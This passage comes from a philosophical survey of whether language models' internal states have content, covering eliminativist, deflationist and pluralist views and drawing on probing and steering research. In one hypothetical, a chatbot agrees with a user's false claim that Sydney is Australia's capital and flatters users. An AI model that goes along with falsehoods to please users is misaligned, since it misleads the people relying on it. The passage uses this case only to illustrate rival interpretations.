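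Someone might argue instead that the model is a lookup table that accepts approximate matches. Yetman imagines a translation program that sorts English words by the pairs of letters they contain. The word "kitty" is new to the program, but it shares *ki*, *it* and *tt* with "kitten", so the program translates both as *chaton*. Yetman replies that the program's groupings are themselves learned representations of features of the input. Yetman also argues that a language model could be a compressed copy of its training text and still have representations, since compression may be how a model forms them.

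This reply is not enough, because an eliminativist can agree that the program groups words by their letters and still deny that the groupings are about anything. Yetman treats look-up and representation as the only serious options, and so takes the evidence against look-up to show that some processing is representational. But Yetman also argues that behaviour alone never proves that a system uses representations. A driver who reaches a school by an unfamiliar route may have used a map, tried every street or kept turning right. The Othello and colour results are therefore strong evidence against pure look-up but only suggestive evidence of content. Yetman turns to probes and interventions for better evidence, but an eliminativist will try to describe those results in causal terms too.

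### Theories that presuppose content

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, criticises theories of content rather than claims about models. Wu asks how a physical system that represents nothing comes to have its first representation. To count as a representation in Wu's demanding sense, a state must be directed at something, the system must use it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and it must be able to be wrong by the system's own standards, not just an observer's.

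The argument starts from the requirement that an explanation of a system's first representation must not assume that the system already has representations. Wu argues that five leading approaches break this requirement when applied to the question. Fodor, for instance, pointed out that if we learn a concept by testing hypotheses, the concept must already appear in one of them. Teleosemantics appeals to selection, but according to Wu it applies only to states that a system already uses as guiding representations. If we ask where that organisation came from, the same theories assume more organisation of the same kind, so the explanation never reaches a system without representations.

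Every theory leaves something unexplained, but Wu thinks this case is worse. Classical geneticists could take genes for granted because they were explaining inheritance, not genes. A theory that assumes content to explain the first content is more like one that appeals to genetic replication to explain the first replicator.

The charge that teleosemantics is circular seems the weakest part of the eliminativist case. A realist can describe use in causal terms by saying that a state changes later computation, that the change reduces error, and that training keeps the weights responsible. None of this assumes that the system uses the state *as a representation*. Wu answers that a physical description does not explain why the state counts as a representation. But the realist claims that being a representation just is having this kind of use and history, much as being water is being H₂O. People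 can reject that claim, but it isn't circular.

Even if Wu is right, eliminativism does not follow, and Wu says explicitly that the paper is not meant to prove that language models lack content. An eliminativist would need the further premise that a state has no content unless some theory can explain how the first contentful state arose. Since Wu's regress concerns every physical system, that premise would imply that brains lack content too.

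Wu cites some studies in which language models did worse when the usual associations between words no longer led to the right answer, although the logic of the problem had not changed. Grzankowski and colleagues reply to arguments of this type that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. The mistake shows that people sometimes answer by association, but nobody infers that they can do nothing else.

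### Content and living things

Enactivists explain minds by what organisms do in their surroundings, and many are wary of inner representations. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin defend a radical version, which holds that animals without language engage with the world without any content, and that content appears only when organisms take part in shared linguistic practices. If an argument against content in language models would also rule out content in brains, that is less of an objection for radical enactivists, because they already accept that much of what brains do involves no content.

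Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, builds on this view. A cat stalking a mouse follows the mouse's position and speed without having anything in its head that is true or false. A child likewise engages with cats before learning the word "cat", and the word then attaches to experience the child already has. Cojocariu argues that no amount of text can replace this first stage.

The argument bears directly on realism because it disputes what training selects for. A frog that fails to track flies goes hungry, whereas training selects a language model for producing adequate language. Human raters know about the world, but the model receives only their scores for pieces of text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from the raters, and that its own states track only text.

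To illustrate this, Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring a language model trained on Earth. Their language changes as "outside" comes to mean a lethal vacuum, but the model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. Its suggestions will change only when developers train a model on what the settlers write. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

The comparison does not support the argument well, because a map of Earth is still about Earth wherever we take it. A settler who forgot where they were and went out for fresh air would have a false belief, and a false belief must have content. The example shows that a model with fixed weights does not adapt to new surroundings, but not that its states lack content.

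Cojocariu's point about selection is harder to answer. If only a creature with something at stake can have states with functions, training cannot give a language model any. Shea's theory does not require this, since it allows functions to come from learning through feedback as well as from survival. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that anyone who argues that a system has the wrong kind of causal history must show that the right kind is necessary, which is usually in dispute. Cojocariu also contrasts the frog's state, which the fly controls from moment to moment, with a model's states, which have only a distant causal link to the world. But a historian's thoughts about Aristotle also have only a distant causal link to him, so direct control cannot be necessary for all content.

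Cojocariu denies only that a language model's states represent the world, and accepts that they model the patterns of language use very accurately. An eliminativist would need a separate argument that this modelling involves no content.

### Structure without an interpretation

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue mainly that a model's outputs have no meaning because the model has no intentions. Part of their case concerns internal states, and it starts with the AND-gate, an electronic component that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. If 1 and 0 stand for true and false, the gate computes the logical "and". But they could equally stand for bright and dim, or high and low voltage, and nothing in the pattern of ones and zeros favours one reading. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's vectors are likewise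 open to infinitely many interpretations.

Appealing to what causes the vectors does not solve the problem, they argue, because most effects do not represent their causes. They also imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with English grammar but very different meanings. If English\* texts had the same statistics as English texts, training on them would produce the same weights and outputs, despite the difference in meaning.

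This is a strong argument against the view that internal structure alone fixes content, but most realists also require use and history. If they hold that a trained model differs in content from a randomly generated duplicate, they can accept the English\* example too.

The argument may also imply that people's beliefs have no content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a person's implicit beliefs as internal units that correspond to things and whose properties correlate with the properties of those things. A pattern of neurons has as many possible interpretations as a pattern of activations, so something besides the pattern must settle what a person's beliefs are about. If learning or causal contact settles this for people, we need to know whether a language model's training provides enough of either to do the same, and the AND-gate example doesn't show whether it does.

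One of their supporting points is mistaken. They say that a model cannot separate the two meanings of "bat" because it encodes the word in the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. The token does start with the same vector in both cases, but once attention has mixed in information from the surrounding words, its activations can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket.

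Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that if language models have any implicit beliefs, these concern statistical relations between tokens. So their view, too, allows for content about text.

### A finding restated without content

The claim that interpretability could do without talk of content is easier to defend than the claim that internal states have no content. Researchers would at least have a term to use instead, since *Use and usability* (2026) uses "internal state" for measured states that may or may not be representations.

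Take the finding about grammatical number. A realist says that the model represents the subject as singular or plural and uses this to choose a verb. An eliminativist can replace this with a causal chain:

number of the subject → position of the activation along *v* → odds of "are" over "is".

Probes provide the evidence for the first link, and erasing the information about number provides it for the second.

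The restatement keeps every measurement and predicts the same results for new interventions. It is also just as general, although generality was Yetman's and Shea's reason for talking about content. "The subject is plural" describes sentences that may have no words in common, and an eliminativist can use it to describe the cause without saying that anything in the model is *about* the subject. Eliminativism also has the advantage of not having to answer Williams and colleagues' question of what makes a state represent cats instead of dogs or cat-shaped things.

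The restatement leaves out error inside the model. Suppose that after "The key to the cabinets" the activation lies on the plural side, and the model writes "are". In causal terms, "cabinets" moved the activation, and the activation raised the odds of "are". The only mistake is in the output, which breaks a rule of English. This account is enough for someone who wants to repair the model, since it shows what to change. But suppose another part of the model compensates, and the model writes "is". A realist can say that one state was false and the model recovered, whereas on the causal account there was no mistake.

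An eliminativist could reply that the activation was in an unusual place for a singular subject. But if the activation fell on the plural side for most sentences of this kind, that would be the usual place, and a realist would still call the state false. A better reply is that the state failed to do what training had kept it for. Researchers could investigate whether training did keep it for that reason. But an eliminativist who accepts this has accepted everything that teleosemantics uses to define misrepresentation, and the remaining disagreement is about whether to use the word "content".

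## Deflationism: real states, with content supplied by the explainer

The philosopher Frances Egan would keep the word "content", but on her view, researchers who say what an internal state represents aren't reporting a further fact about the system. This view is also called content pragmatism.

Egan's *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* sums it up in three claims:

1. Treating a state as a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about.
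2. Content is not essential to a state. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
3. People always ascribe content for a purpose, as a way of describing features of the state that don't themselves involve meaning.

Realists spend most of their effort looking for the relation that Egan says we can do without.

### The adder and the gloss

Egan's main illustration is a machine that adds, which Egan describes with two mappings. The *realization function* sorts the machine's physical states into kinds, ignoring differences that don't affect how it works. If the machine runs on voltages, for example, everything from 1.9 to 2.1 volts might count as the same kind of state. The *interpretation function*, *f*, then assigns a number to each kind. The machine adds if, whenever states *s*₁ and *s*₂ together cause state *s*₃,

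*f*(*s*₃) = *f*(*s*₁) + *f*(*s*₂).

So the states we read as 2 and 3 must cause the one we read as 5.

The states are the vehicles, and the numbers are what Egan calls their mathematical content. But the same machine could add up prices in a shop or votes in an election. Egan calls these task-specific contents cognitive contents. She notes in *How to Think about Mental Content* that mappings are easy to come by, and nothing in the machine's workings favours prices over votes.

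Egan finds the same division in theories of the brain. David Marr's theory of vision includes a filter that takes in the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and computes how sharply the intensity changes across it. The filter would compute the same function inside an auditory system, or on a planet where light behaved differently. The theory proper, as she calls it, covers this function, the steps that compute it and the structures that carry out the steps. It also includes general facts about the surroundings, such as that sharp changes in intensity often occur at the edges of objects. Together these explain how the filter helps an animal see. A theorist who adds that one of the structures represents an edge supplies an intentional gloss, an informal description that connects the mathematics with the original question of how animals see what is where.

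The gloss also helps people keep track of what is happening inside a complicated system, and early in research it can stand in for a mechanism that nobody has worked out yet. It lets us talk about mistakes too. In poor light, a shadow may trigger the structure that the theorist glosses as *edge*. We then say that the animal mistook a shadow for an edge, although the filter computed its usual function. On Egan's view, this is a mistake only relative to the task of seeing.

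This lets a deflationist describe internal errors, which a purely causal description of a language model leaves out. Suppose that after "The key to the cabinets", the model's activation falls on the side associated with plural subjects. A deflationist who glosses that activation as *the subject is plural* can call it false, since "key" is singular, without treating the falsity as a further fact about the model.

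### Why Egan thinks the facts run out

Egan's case against realism rests on the fact that realists still disagree about whether the frog's state represents flies, food or small dark moving things. Egan thinks the choice depends on what we want to explain. We would choose *fly* to explain the frog's place in its environment, *food* to explain how it survives, and *small dark moving thing* to explain how its prey-catching mechanism works.

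Shea looks for a fact that settles what the frog's state represents. Responding to nutritious things directly explains how the frog gets fed, whereas responding to small dark things helps to explain it only if we add that such things are usually nutritious. Shea therefore takes the correlation with nutritious things to fix the content. In *Content is pragmatic* (2020), Egan replies that the frog exploits all these correlations equally. Shea's preferred explanation has fewer steps, but the preference for fewer steps comes from the people explaining the frog's behavior.

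This reply seems too quick. Whatever anyone prefers, food keeps the frog alive, and darkness matters only because it goes along with food. Egan is more convincing when she says that Shea's explanation is the direct one only once we have specified that we want to explain getting fed. Shea would answer that natural selection specifies what needs explaining. For a language model, the corresponding question is what training selected the state for, and a realist who can't answer that has little basis for preferring one content to another.

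### One direction with three glosses

Egan developed this account for theories of the brain. She allows that patterns of activation in artificial neural networks can be vehicles, but the following application to a language model is not hers.

Suppose researchers find a direction in a chatbot along which true statements usually have high projections and false ones low, and steering upwards along it makes the model more likely to agree with a statement. In one conversation, the user has insisted that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the model has gone along with it. The projection for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is now high. Such a change is plausible, since researchers have found directions that shift over a conversation. Here are three possible interpretations of the high projection.

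| Gloss on the high projection | Verdict on the state | Who might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| *This is true* | Mistaken | Someone checking the model's facts |
| *This is what I am expected to say* | Correct | Someone explaining why the model flatters users |
| *This is accepted in this conversation* | Correct | Someone explaining how the model sticks to a premise |

The causes and effects are the same in every row. A realist has to say which verdict is right, while a deflationist can use whichever gloss helps with the question at hand.

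Egan's closest case is an imaginary visual mechanism called Visua. On Earth, its states correlate with the edges of objects. On Twin Earth, where light behaves differently, the states of a physically identical mechanism correlate with shadows. A theorist could invent a content that covers both, *edgedow*, and write one textbook for the two planets. In Egan's story, readers on each planet need an appendix to relate the book to their original questions. We could likewise gloss the chatbot's direction as *acceptable by whatever standard is in force*. That would cover both the Sydney conversation and a geography exam, but someone checking facts would still have to work out when the standard was truth.

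Deflationism appeals to interpretability researchers mainly because it lets them label a direction "Golden Gate Bridge" without first settling whether it represents the bridge, text about the bridge or the words themselves. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, which defends a larger role for content, gives a similar example from brain research. A neuroscientist who says that some neural activity represents faces could have said "face-like shape" or "two dots above a curved line" instead. According to Egan, the only reason to prefer "face" is that readers grasp it most easily.

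Williams and colleagues relay a warning from the philosopher David Chalmers that talk of "features" hides differences between kinds of content. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" names an object, and a name on its own is neither correct nor incorrect. If researchers want to say that the model made an internal mistake, they need a label that is a full statement, such as *this passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge*.

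### Can a gloss be wrong?

Egan limits what content we can assign to suit our purposes. We couldn't justifiably gloss a system's states as representing the Dow Jones share index unless the states followed the index, which, barring a miracle, would take a causal connection. The system must also use the states in a way that helps with the task we are explaining. The gloss *this is true* would therefore be wrong if the chatbot's direction followed only how confident a sentence sounded, or if it followed truth but made no difference to anything the model did.

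When two glosses fit the facts equally well, neither is wrong, though one may be more useful. But experiments can often show that one fits better. A face in profile doesn't show two dots above a curved line, so if the neurons still respond to it, "face" is the more accurate description.

It is harder to tell whether a gloss is wrong or the gloss is right and the state misrepresents. Suppose the chatbot's projection matches the truth for 97 per cent of plain factual statements, but for only 40 per cent in conversations where the user has insisted on something false. Either the state often misrepresents in those conversations or *true* is the wrong gloss for them. Egan counts a case as misrepresentation when something other than the state's normal cause has triggered it, which requires a notion of the system's normal environment. A frog's normal environment is fairly clear. A language model's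 might be predicting web pages or talking to users, and a researcher would have to choose. The direction's error rate would then depend on that choice as well as on the gloss.

Two other views are easy to confuse with Egan's. Fictionalists regard talk of mental representations as a convenient fiction. *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (Orlandi 2026) compares such talk to describing subatomic particles as tiny planets. Egan objects that vehicles have effects, which fictional things can't have. On Daniel Dennett's interpretationism, roughly, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. We could do that with a chatbot without knowing anything about its insides, but Egan's account requires internal structures whose causal roles don't depend on anyone's interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental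 Representation* places Dennett "perhaps" among the eliminativists.

### Neander's argument that the view collapses

Karen Neander, who took the toad's states to represent visible features of its prey, doubted that Egan had found a distinct position. In *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, she asks whether ascribing content will still be useful in the long run, all things considered. If it won't, the pragmatist is an eliminativist who accepts such ascriptions for now. But if it will still be useful, content seems to be real, and the pragmatist is an ordinary realist, or what Neander calls a naturalist.

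In the discussion that followed, Egan replied that we will need to ascribe content for as long as we see ourselves as creatures who solve problems and sometimes make mistakes, so the view isn't eliminativist. The best reply available to Egan on the other half of the dilemma is a comparison with measurement, which Orlandi quotes from Egan's book. We describe temperatures with numbers, and always will, without supposing that temperature has all the properties of numbers. But whichever of two objects is hotter in Celsius is also hotter in Fahrenheit, whereas a state can be mistaken under one gloss and not under another. The comparison therefore doesn't explain how content could help us say when a system has gone wrong if there is no fact about whether it has.

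Neander also argues that different explanatory purposes rarely produce conflicting contents. An ecologist needs the concept of prey to explain the toad's place in the food chain, but that doesn't show that the toad's states represent prey, because only explanations of the toad's own abilities bear on what its states represent. Explaining a further ability usually adds to the content without contradicting it. For example, one state can represent both that something worm-like is moving and roughly where it is.

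This is a good objection to the table's method of choosing glosses. Someone checking a chatbot's facts needs the concept of truth, but it doesn't follow that the direction represents truth. The objection doesn't rule out the other two glosses, because the model does flatter users and stick to premises. But those two can conflict. If a user who knows that Canberra is the capital asks the model to argue for Sydney, the user expects it to say "Sydney is the capital", but nobody in the conversation accepts that. So Neander's restriction reduces the number of candidates but doesn't always leave just one. If two methods supported rival contents equally well, Neander would say that the state really has one content relative to each method, which is closer to pluralism than to deflationism.

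Neander objects that purposes have contents too, which she calls "a whopping big worry". A researcher who aims to explain flattery is in a mental state about flattery, and the pragmatist has to explain what makes it about flattery. Egan answers that she is describing how cognitive scientists ascribe content, not offering a theory of what content really is. Neander responds that Egan's view is then no rival to naturalism, and that the two of them may not disagree much.

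Egan's answer works better for language models than for brains, because the purposes it appeals to belong to people rather than to the model. It can therefore explain the model's content without assuming that the model already has some. But whatever gives people's purposes their content might also be present in the model. If that content comes from a history of learning, for instance, a direction in the model could have content that nobody had ascribed to it. A deflationist about language models can't rule this out without some account of human thought.

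Chirimuuta's *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal* defends everyday talk about thought. It argues that scientific explanations cite only causes as a matter of method, so the fact that they leave out content is no evidence that content is less real than causes. In her *Author’s Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan says that we don't have to choose between the scientific and everyday pictures of ourselves, and that she objects only to theories that mix them up. Chirimuuta's argument supports the content of people's thoughts more than the content of a direction in a model, because we routinely ask people for their reasons and have no such practice with directions.

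### Whether content would add anything

Orlandi disputes the step from indeterminacy to deflationism. Even if we can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing or that our interests determine what they represent. The same kind of state might have had a different content in another system, but that doesn't show that it lacks content in this one. The English word "gift" is meaningful even though the German word *Gift* means poison.

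These criticisms seem right. Egan's stronger argument is that correlations, causal roles and facts about the surroundings already explain why a system succeeds or fails. Orlandi says that a realist will ask why an interpretation of the system predicts its behaviour so well, and will answer that its states really have content. In the adder's case, though, the interpretation works simply because someone built the machine so that its states cause one another in the right pattern. In a language model, training produces the pattern, and the realist has to show that the training history does more than explain how the pattern arose.

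Egan's argument is close to the eliminativist's, so she needs a reason to keep content at all. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that a deflated notion of content removes the main motive for positing mental representations. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, report a similar view from John Krakauer and William Ramsey, who think neuroscientists can get equivalent benefits from explanations in terms of causal mediators. Egan can agree about the explanations, but in *Explaining representation* she keeps the gloss because a theory has to "double back" and show that it has answered the questions common sense began with. People want to know whether a chatbot can tell truth from falsehood, and a list of projections and steering effects doesn't answer that question until someone connects the list to it.

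### Whether the vehicles are any more real

Another objection concerns vehicles. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that Egan can't be a realist about vehicles while treating content as a gloss, because researchers use content to find the vehicles. Neuroscientists look for a signal that correlates with something in the experiment, such as a cue, and provisionally take the signal to represent it. They then revise their hypotheses about the vehicle, its content and its function together, and may conclude that the vehicle is a population of cells rather than a single cell.

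Interpretability researchers do much the same when they find a "truth" direction by sorting statements into true and false and comparing the activations. If they sorted the same statements by what a user would like to hear, they would probably get a different direction.

Egan, in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, answers that the cue is an objective factor that helps determine which content we ascribe, not the content itself. The causal relation between cue and signal belongs in the theory proper. A provisional label can guide the search, and researchers can revise it once they know what the signal responds to. This is convincing, because we can sort statements by whether they are true without supposing that anything in the model is about truth, and the direction we find will have the same effects whatever we call it. But if each way of sorting yields a direction with some effect, we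 still need to know which direction the model relies on when nobody is steering it.

Shagrir raises a different threat to the vehicles in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. Take an electronic gate whose output is low when both inputs are low and high otherwise. If high voltage stands for *true*, the gate computes "or", but if low voltage stands for *true*, it computes "and". Shagrir connects the gate to sensors and an arm in two ways, so that "or" explains the arm's movements in one set-up and "and" explains them in the other. The difference seems to depend on what the voltages represent, so if content is a gloss, what the gate computes is partly a gloss too. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan says that the difference lies in which voltages the gate receives and how it responds, which are ordinary causal facts. These facts do explain the arm's movements. But as Shagrir points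 out, if they do so without our having to choose between "or" and "and", mathematical content looks as optional as cognitive content.

*Author's Reply to Frances Egan* goes further and rejects realism about vehicles, because computational models of the brain are idealised. Marr's filter, for example, assumes infinite precision. Egan's realism about vehicles is easier to defend for language models, since researchers know exactly what arithmetic the software carries out. They know much less about which directions in a model's activations matter, since sparse autoencoders find different ones under different settings. Realism about a particular direction would require evidence that later layers respond to that direction and not just to others close to it.

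## Pluralism: more than one kind of content in the same model

Realists, eliminativists and deflationists mostly argue as though one account must cover every internal state of a language model. Pluralists doubt this, but they disagree about what there is more than one of. At least four separate claims go by the name:

- Vehicle pluralism: a model contains several kinds of vehicle, in several formats.
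- Relation pluralism: different relations can give different states their content.
- Concept pluralism: researchers in different sciences mean different things by "representation", and more than one of these meanings is legitimate.
- Content pluralism: a single vehicle can have several contents, depending on which part of the system uses it (its consumer) or on the range of conditions in which the system is running (its regime).

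Only content pluralism conflicts with the idea that each state has one content. A model could have numbers that stand for words, a direction that represents whether the subject is plural, and distances between city vectors that represent distances on the ground. These three kinds of vehicle may get their content from convention, correlation and structural correspondence respectively. A neuroscientist and a philosopher may also mean different things when they say that the model "represents" the cities. Each vehicle could still have exactly one content, which determines when it misrepresents.

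### Vehicles and formats

A format is roughly the way a representation carries its content. A map and a set of written instructions can describe the same route in different formats. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that transformers use several formats, and compares this to natural language, in which words refer to objects, sentences have truth conditions, and other devices mark whether the speaker is asserting something or asking.

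The simplest format is purely nominal. Software gives each token a number, so "cat" might be 9,246 and "dog" 317, but the size of the number has nothing to do with cats or dogs. If we shuffled all the numbers and reordered the model's input and output tables to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Directions are different, because activations can vary in how far they extend along them.

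Mallory also counts relations between activations as vehicles, because attention makes them available to the rest of the model. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry out the attention operation side by side with different weights. To decide how much information to pass from one token to another, a head computes a score:

score = (*Ax*) · (*By*)

Here *x* is the activation of the token that receives the information, *y* is the activation of the token that supplies it, and *A* and *B* are the head's trained matrices. The dot stands for the same multiplying and adding as in a projection. *Ax* is the query and *By* is the key.

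Suppose that in "The student chose the class because it was easy", the query for "it" is (2, 1), the key for "class" is (2, 1) and the key for "student" is (1, −1). The scores are then 5 for "class" and 1 for "student". If these were the only candidates, and ignoring a scaling step that most models include, the head would give "class" about 98 per cent of the weight. The weights depend on the query as well as the keys. If the query were (1, −1), the scores would be 1 for "class" and 2 for "student", so "student" would get more weight.

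The dot product thus makes the model sensitive to relations, as structural correspondence requires, at least between pairs of tokens. A recurrent neural network, an older design, compresses the text it has read so far into one vector, and Mallory says it has no operation for comparing the vectors of different words. The same geometry could therefore be a vehicle of representation in a transformer but have no effect in a recurrent network.

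Mallory describes the relation as a distance, but this is only approximately right. The dot product also depends on the vectors' lengths, and a head compares queries with keys rather than comparing the activations themselves. Two heads can therefore respond to different relations between the same two activations.

Mallory used to require that a structural correspondence be a partial isomorphism, which pairs items one to one and preserves the relations between them, though it may leave some items out. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, argues that we need only a homomorphism, which preserves relations but doesn't have to be one-to-one. Maley's example is a thermometer whose liquid rises from 0 to 100 centimetres in one-centimetre steps. It has 101 possible heights, but there are infinitely many temperatures between 0 and 100 °C, so we can't pair each temperature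 with its own height. A homomorphism lets many temperatures share one height, and the thermometer has a limited resolution.

Mallory now agrees, but for a different reason. Mallory's mapping runs from vehicles to things, the reverse of Maley's, so a many-to-one pairing allows redundancy. Language models probably need this, because the activation for "Paris" varies from sentence to sentence, and a strict one-to-one pairing would require each version to stand for something different. But looser matches are easier to find, so it matters more to show that the model uses the match.

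Maley and Mallory still disagree about whether structural representation depends on use. Maley treats it as the same thing as analogue representation, the kind a thermometer has. Mallory says a system has structural representation only when it computes with the relations between its vehicles. On Mallory's view, a direction could be analogue without being structural if a small disturbance to the activation caused only a small error in content, but nothing in the model ever compared two positions along that direction.

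In *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo define a format as a set of constraints on what a system can do with its vehicles, rather than by comparison to maps or sentences. Inner constraints limit the values that each vehicle can take, and outer constraints limit how the value of one vehicle affects the values of others. In their comparison to action figures, one toy's arm may stop anywhere while another's clicks between fixed positions, and moving one leg of a toy may move the other. In a language model, a token's number must come from a fixed vocabulary, which is an inner constraint. An attention head's weights for any one token must add up to 1, so raising one lowers others, which is an outer constraint.

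Format can explain things that content doesn't. Female baboons track how families rank in their troop and how individuals rank within each family. If a baboon stored the ranking as something like a list of sentences, one change of rank would require many separate updates, whereas in something like a family tree, moving one individual would change all its relations at once. Vernazzani and Coelho Mollo take this example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, though they think such analogies with trees and maps can mislead. The place cells in the hippocampus aren't laid out like the places they respond to. There is also evidence that the same system handles "distances" between abstract concepts, so knowing a system's format doesn't tell us what it represents.

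Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that human language relies on richer formats than the transformer can support, and that language models are models of their training text rather than of human abilities. A model could have several formats and still face this limit on their richness, so the limit is compatible with vehicle pluralism.

### Relations that give states their content

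Shea's theory already includes some relation pluralism. A state's content may depend on correlation or on structural correspondence, and the function involved may come from natural selection, survival, learning from feedback or deliberate design. Each of the eight combinations can be enough for content. Shea thinks they resemble one another but doesn't claim that a single set of conditions covers them all. Natural selection and survival presumably don't apply to language models, which leaves four combinations.

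Shea allows pluralism because it removes the pressure to find one theory that covers both animal signals and the maps in a rat's hippocampus. This is a modest motive rather than a positive argument for pluralism, since one theory might still turn out to cover both.

The sources of function often support the same function. For a mountain chickadee, finding food it hid earlier has helped it survive, it has learned from past successes, and natural selection has favoured birds that could do this. But Shea notes that the sources can support different functions. Pre-training and later training may likewise have kept one state in a chatbot for different reasons. Relation pluralism would lead to content pluralism if the resulting functions gave the state different contents, but not if each state had only one relevant function.

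In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) separates two kinds of content. Inferential content comes from relations between expressions, such as the fact that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential content comes from relations between expressions and things, such as cars. Søgaard sorts the debate about language models into five positions and adds a sixth.

| Position | Inferential content | Referential content |
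|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| World models | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches other structures |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, because training connects the model to people who use the words |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only in models trained on human feedback |
| Søgaard's own view | Yes | Yes, through internal structure and outside connections |

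Søgaard makes no assumptions about internal states, so the positions must be adapted somewhat before they apply to directions. But the view in the last row shows how different relations might fix different kinds of content in the same model. Søgaard suggests that internal structure fixes the content of colour words, while connections to speakers fix the content of names. People called James usually have the name because someone gave it to them and others picked it up, not because they fit a description.

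For some words, a model's outside connections don't seem to be enough to fix what it represents. Suppose two models learn from the same text and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on "slams" and the other on "Benny". They have the same connections to speakers, but only the model that relies on "slams" seems to have learned anything about slamming.

Søgaard rejects the chatbots-only position because training on feedback might happen to leave a model's weights unchanged. Two identical models would then differ in content, which Søgaard finds absurd. This argument won't persuade a realist who ties content to history, since on that view a trained model differs in content from a randomly generated duplicate.

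Søgaard also argues that inferential content alone couldn't explain how well the vectors from different models match. The vectors for two languages form such similar patterns that researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. But it seems inferential content could explain this match, because both sets of vectors come from text, and speakers of the two languages draw much the same inferences about, for example, dogs. Matches between language models and image models are better evidence of reference, since image models respond to something other than text.

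The inference-only position is a form of conceptual role semantics, the view that a state gets its content from its role in the system. That role consists of what leads to the state, what the state leads to and how it combines with other states. Søgaard attributes this position to Piantadosi and Hill, who point out that many meaningful terms "have no discernible referent at all". "Perhaps" is a plausible example. The theory suits language models because researchers can study an internal state's role without first deciding how the model is connected to the world.

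The main problem with explaining a state's content by its connections to other states is holism. If every connection contributes to the content, then changing any connection changes the content. Suppose a model treats whales as fish until further training corrects the mistake. We want to say the model was wrong about whales and then got them right. But if the connection with fish helped to give the state its content, the state has a new content after training, and nothing has been corrected. Two models trained on slightly different text might also have no contents in common.

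One reply is that only some connections count, but then we need a principled way of choosing them. Another is that two states can have similar but not identical contents, but then we need to know how similar they must be for one model to disagree with another. Relation pluralists can instead say that the state is about whales throughout because of its connection to people who talk about whales, while its changing role explains how the model reasons about them. Reference would still supply a single standard of correctness, so this isn't content pluralism.

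### Concepts of representation in different sciences

Researchers sometimes disagree about what a state represents only because they use the word "represent" differently. *Use and usability*, a 2026 paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes three concepts of representation. On the broadest, a state represents anything it carries information about. A more demanding concept requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals or in a format the system could use. The third requires the system to actually use the state.

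A signal can carry information without making it easy to use. Signals from the retina, for example, carry information about which object someone is looking at, but the brain has to process them further before a simple classifier could identify the object. This processing can't add information about the object, but it can make the information easier to use. Similarly, no activation in a language model can carry more information about who wrote a prompt than the prompt does, but a later layer may make that information much easier to read.

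A linear probe tests whether information is in a usable format, and steering tests whether the model uses it, so two researchers who disagree about whether a model represents something may both be right in their own terms. At a neuroscience conference in 2024, visitors to a poster about the three concepts of representation placed stickers on a grid to show which concept they used in their thinking and which they used in their publications. The answers varied. Some people used a less demanding concept in print than in thought, but nobody did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that published claims about representation can be weaker than what their authors have in mind.

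*Use and usability* doesn't rank the concepts, because each is better for some purposes. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach in the wrong place, but their visual system still carries as much information as before, so the broadest concept gives us no reason to say that they misrepresent where things are. However, a concept that requires actual use excludes a foreign phrase that someone has memorised without understanding, because the phrase won't guide their behaviour until they have learned more of the language.

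*Use and usability* concludes that the question of which concept is *really* representation becomes much less important. That seems right about the word, but as the paper acknowledges, people who agree that representation requires actual use could still disagree about what the frog's state represents.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *'Neuronal representation' is not a defective concept*, defend the ambiguity for now. Neuroscientists don't yet know which properties of the brain will explain perception or memory, so a precise definition could rule out the right ones. This claim is weaker than concept pluralism because it allows that the field might eventually settle on one concept.

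### One vehicle with several contents

Content pluralism requires more than a state that responds to several things. Pressing on our eyes makes us see flashes because cells in the retina respond to pressure as well as light. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa point out that scientists still say these cells represent light, because they connect only the response to light with the function of vision. On this view, a flash caused by pressure is an error, not a correct representation of pressure.

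The strongest form of content pluralism is the view that one state can have two contents at once, that one can be true while the other is false, and that neither is more real. For example, the sarcastic film review that begins "A triumph" has a high projection onto the toy sentiment direction. Suppose that one attention head uses the projection to match the tone of the wording so far, while another uses it to predict how many stars the reviewer gave. For the first head, the content might be *this text contains words of praise*, which is true, while for the second it might be *the reviewer liked the film*, which is false.

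*Use and usability* gives an example of content that depends on the consumer. A baby's distress may represent only the baby's own condition to the baby, but in the larger system of baby and parent, it represents a need for help. Content might also change with the task. Place cells might represent places during navigation and positions among abstract concepts during another task.

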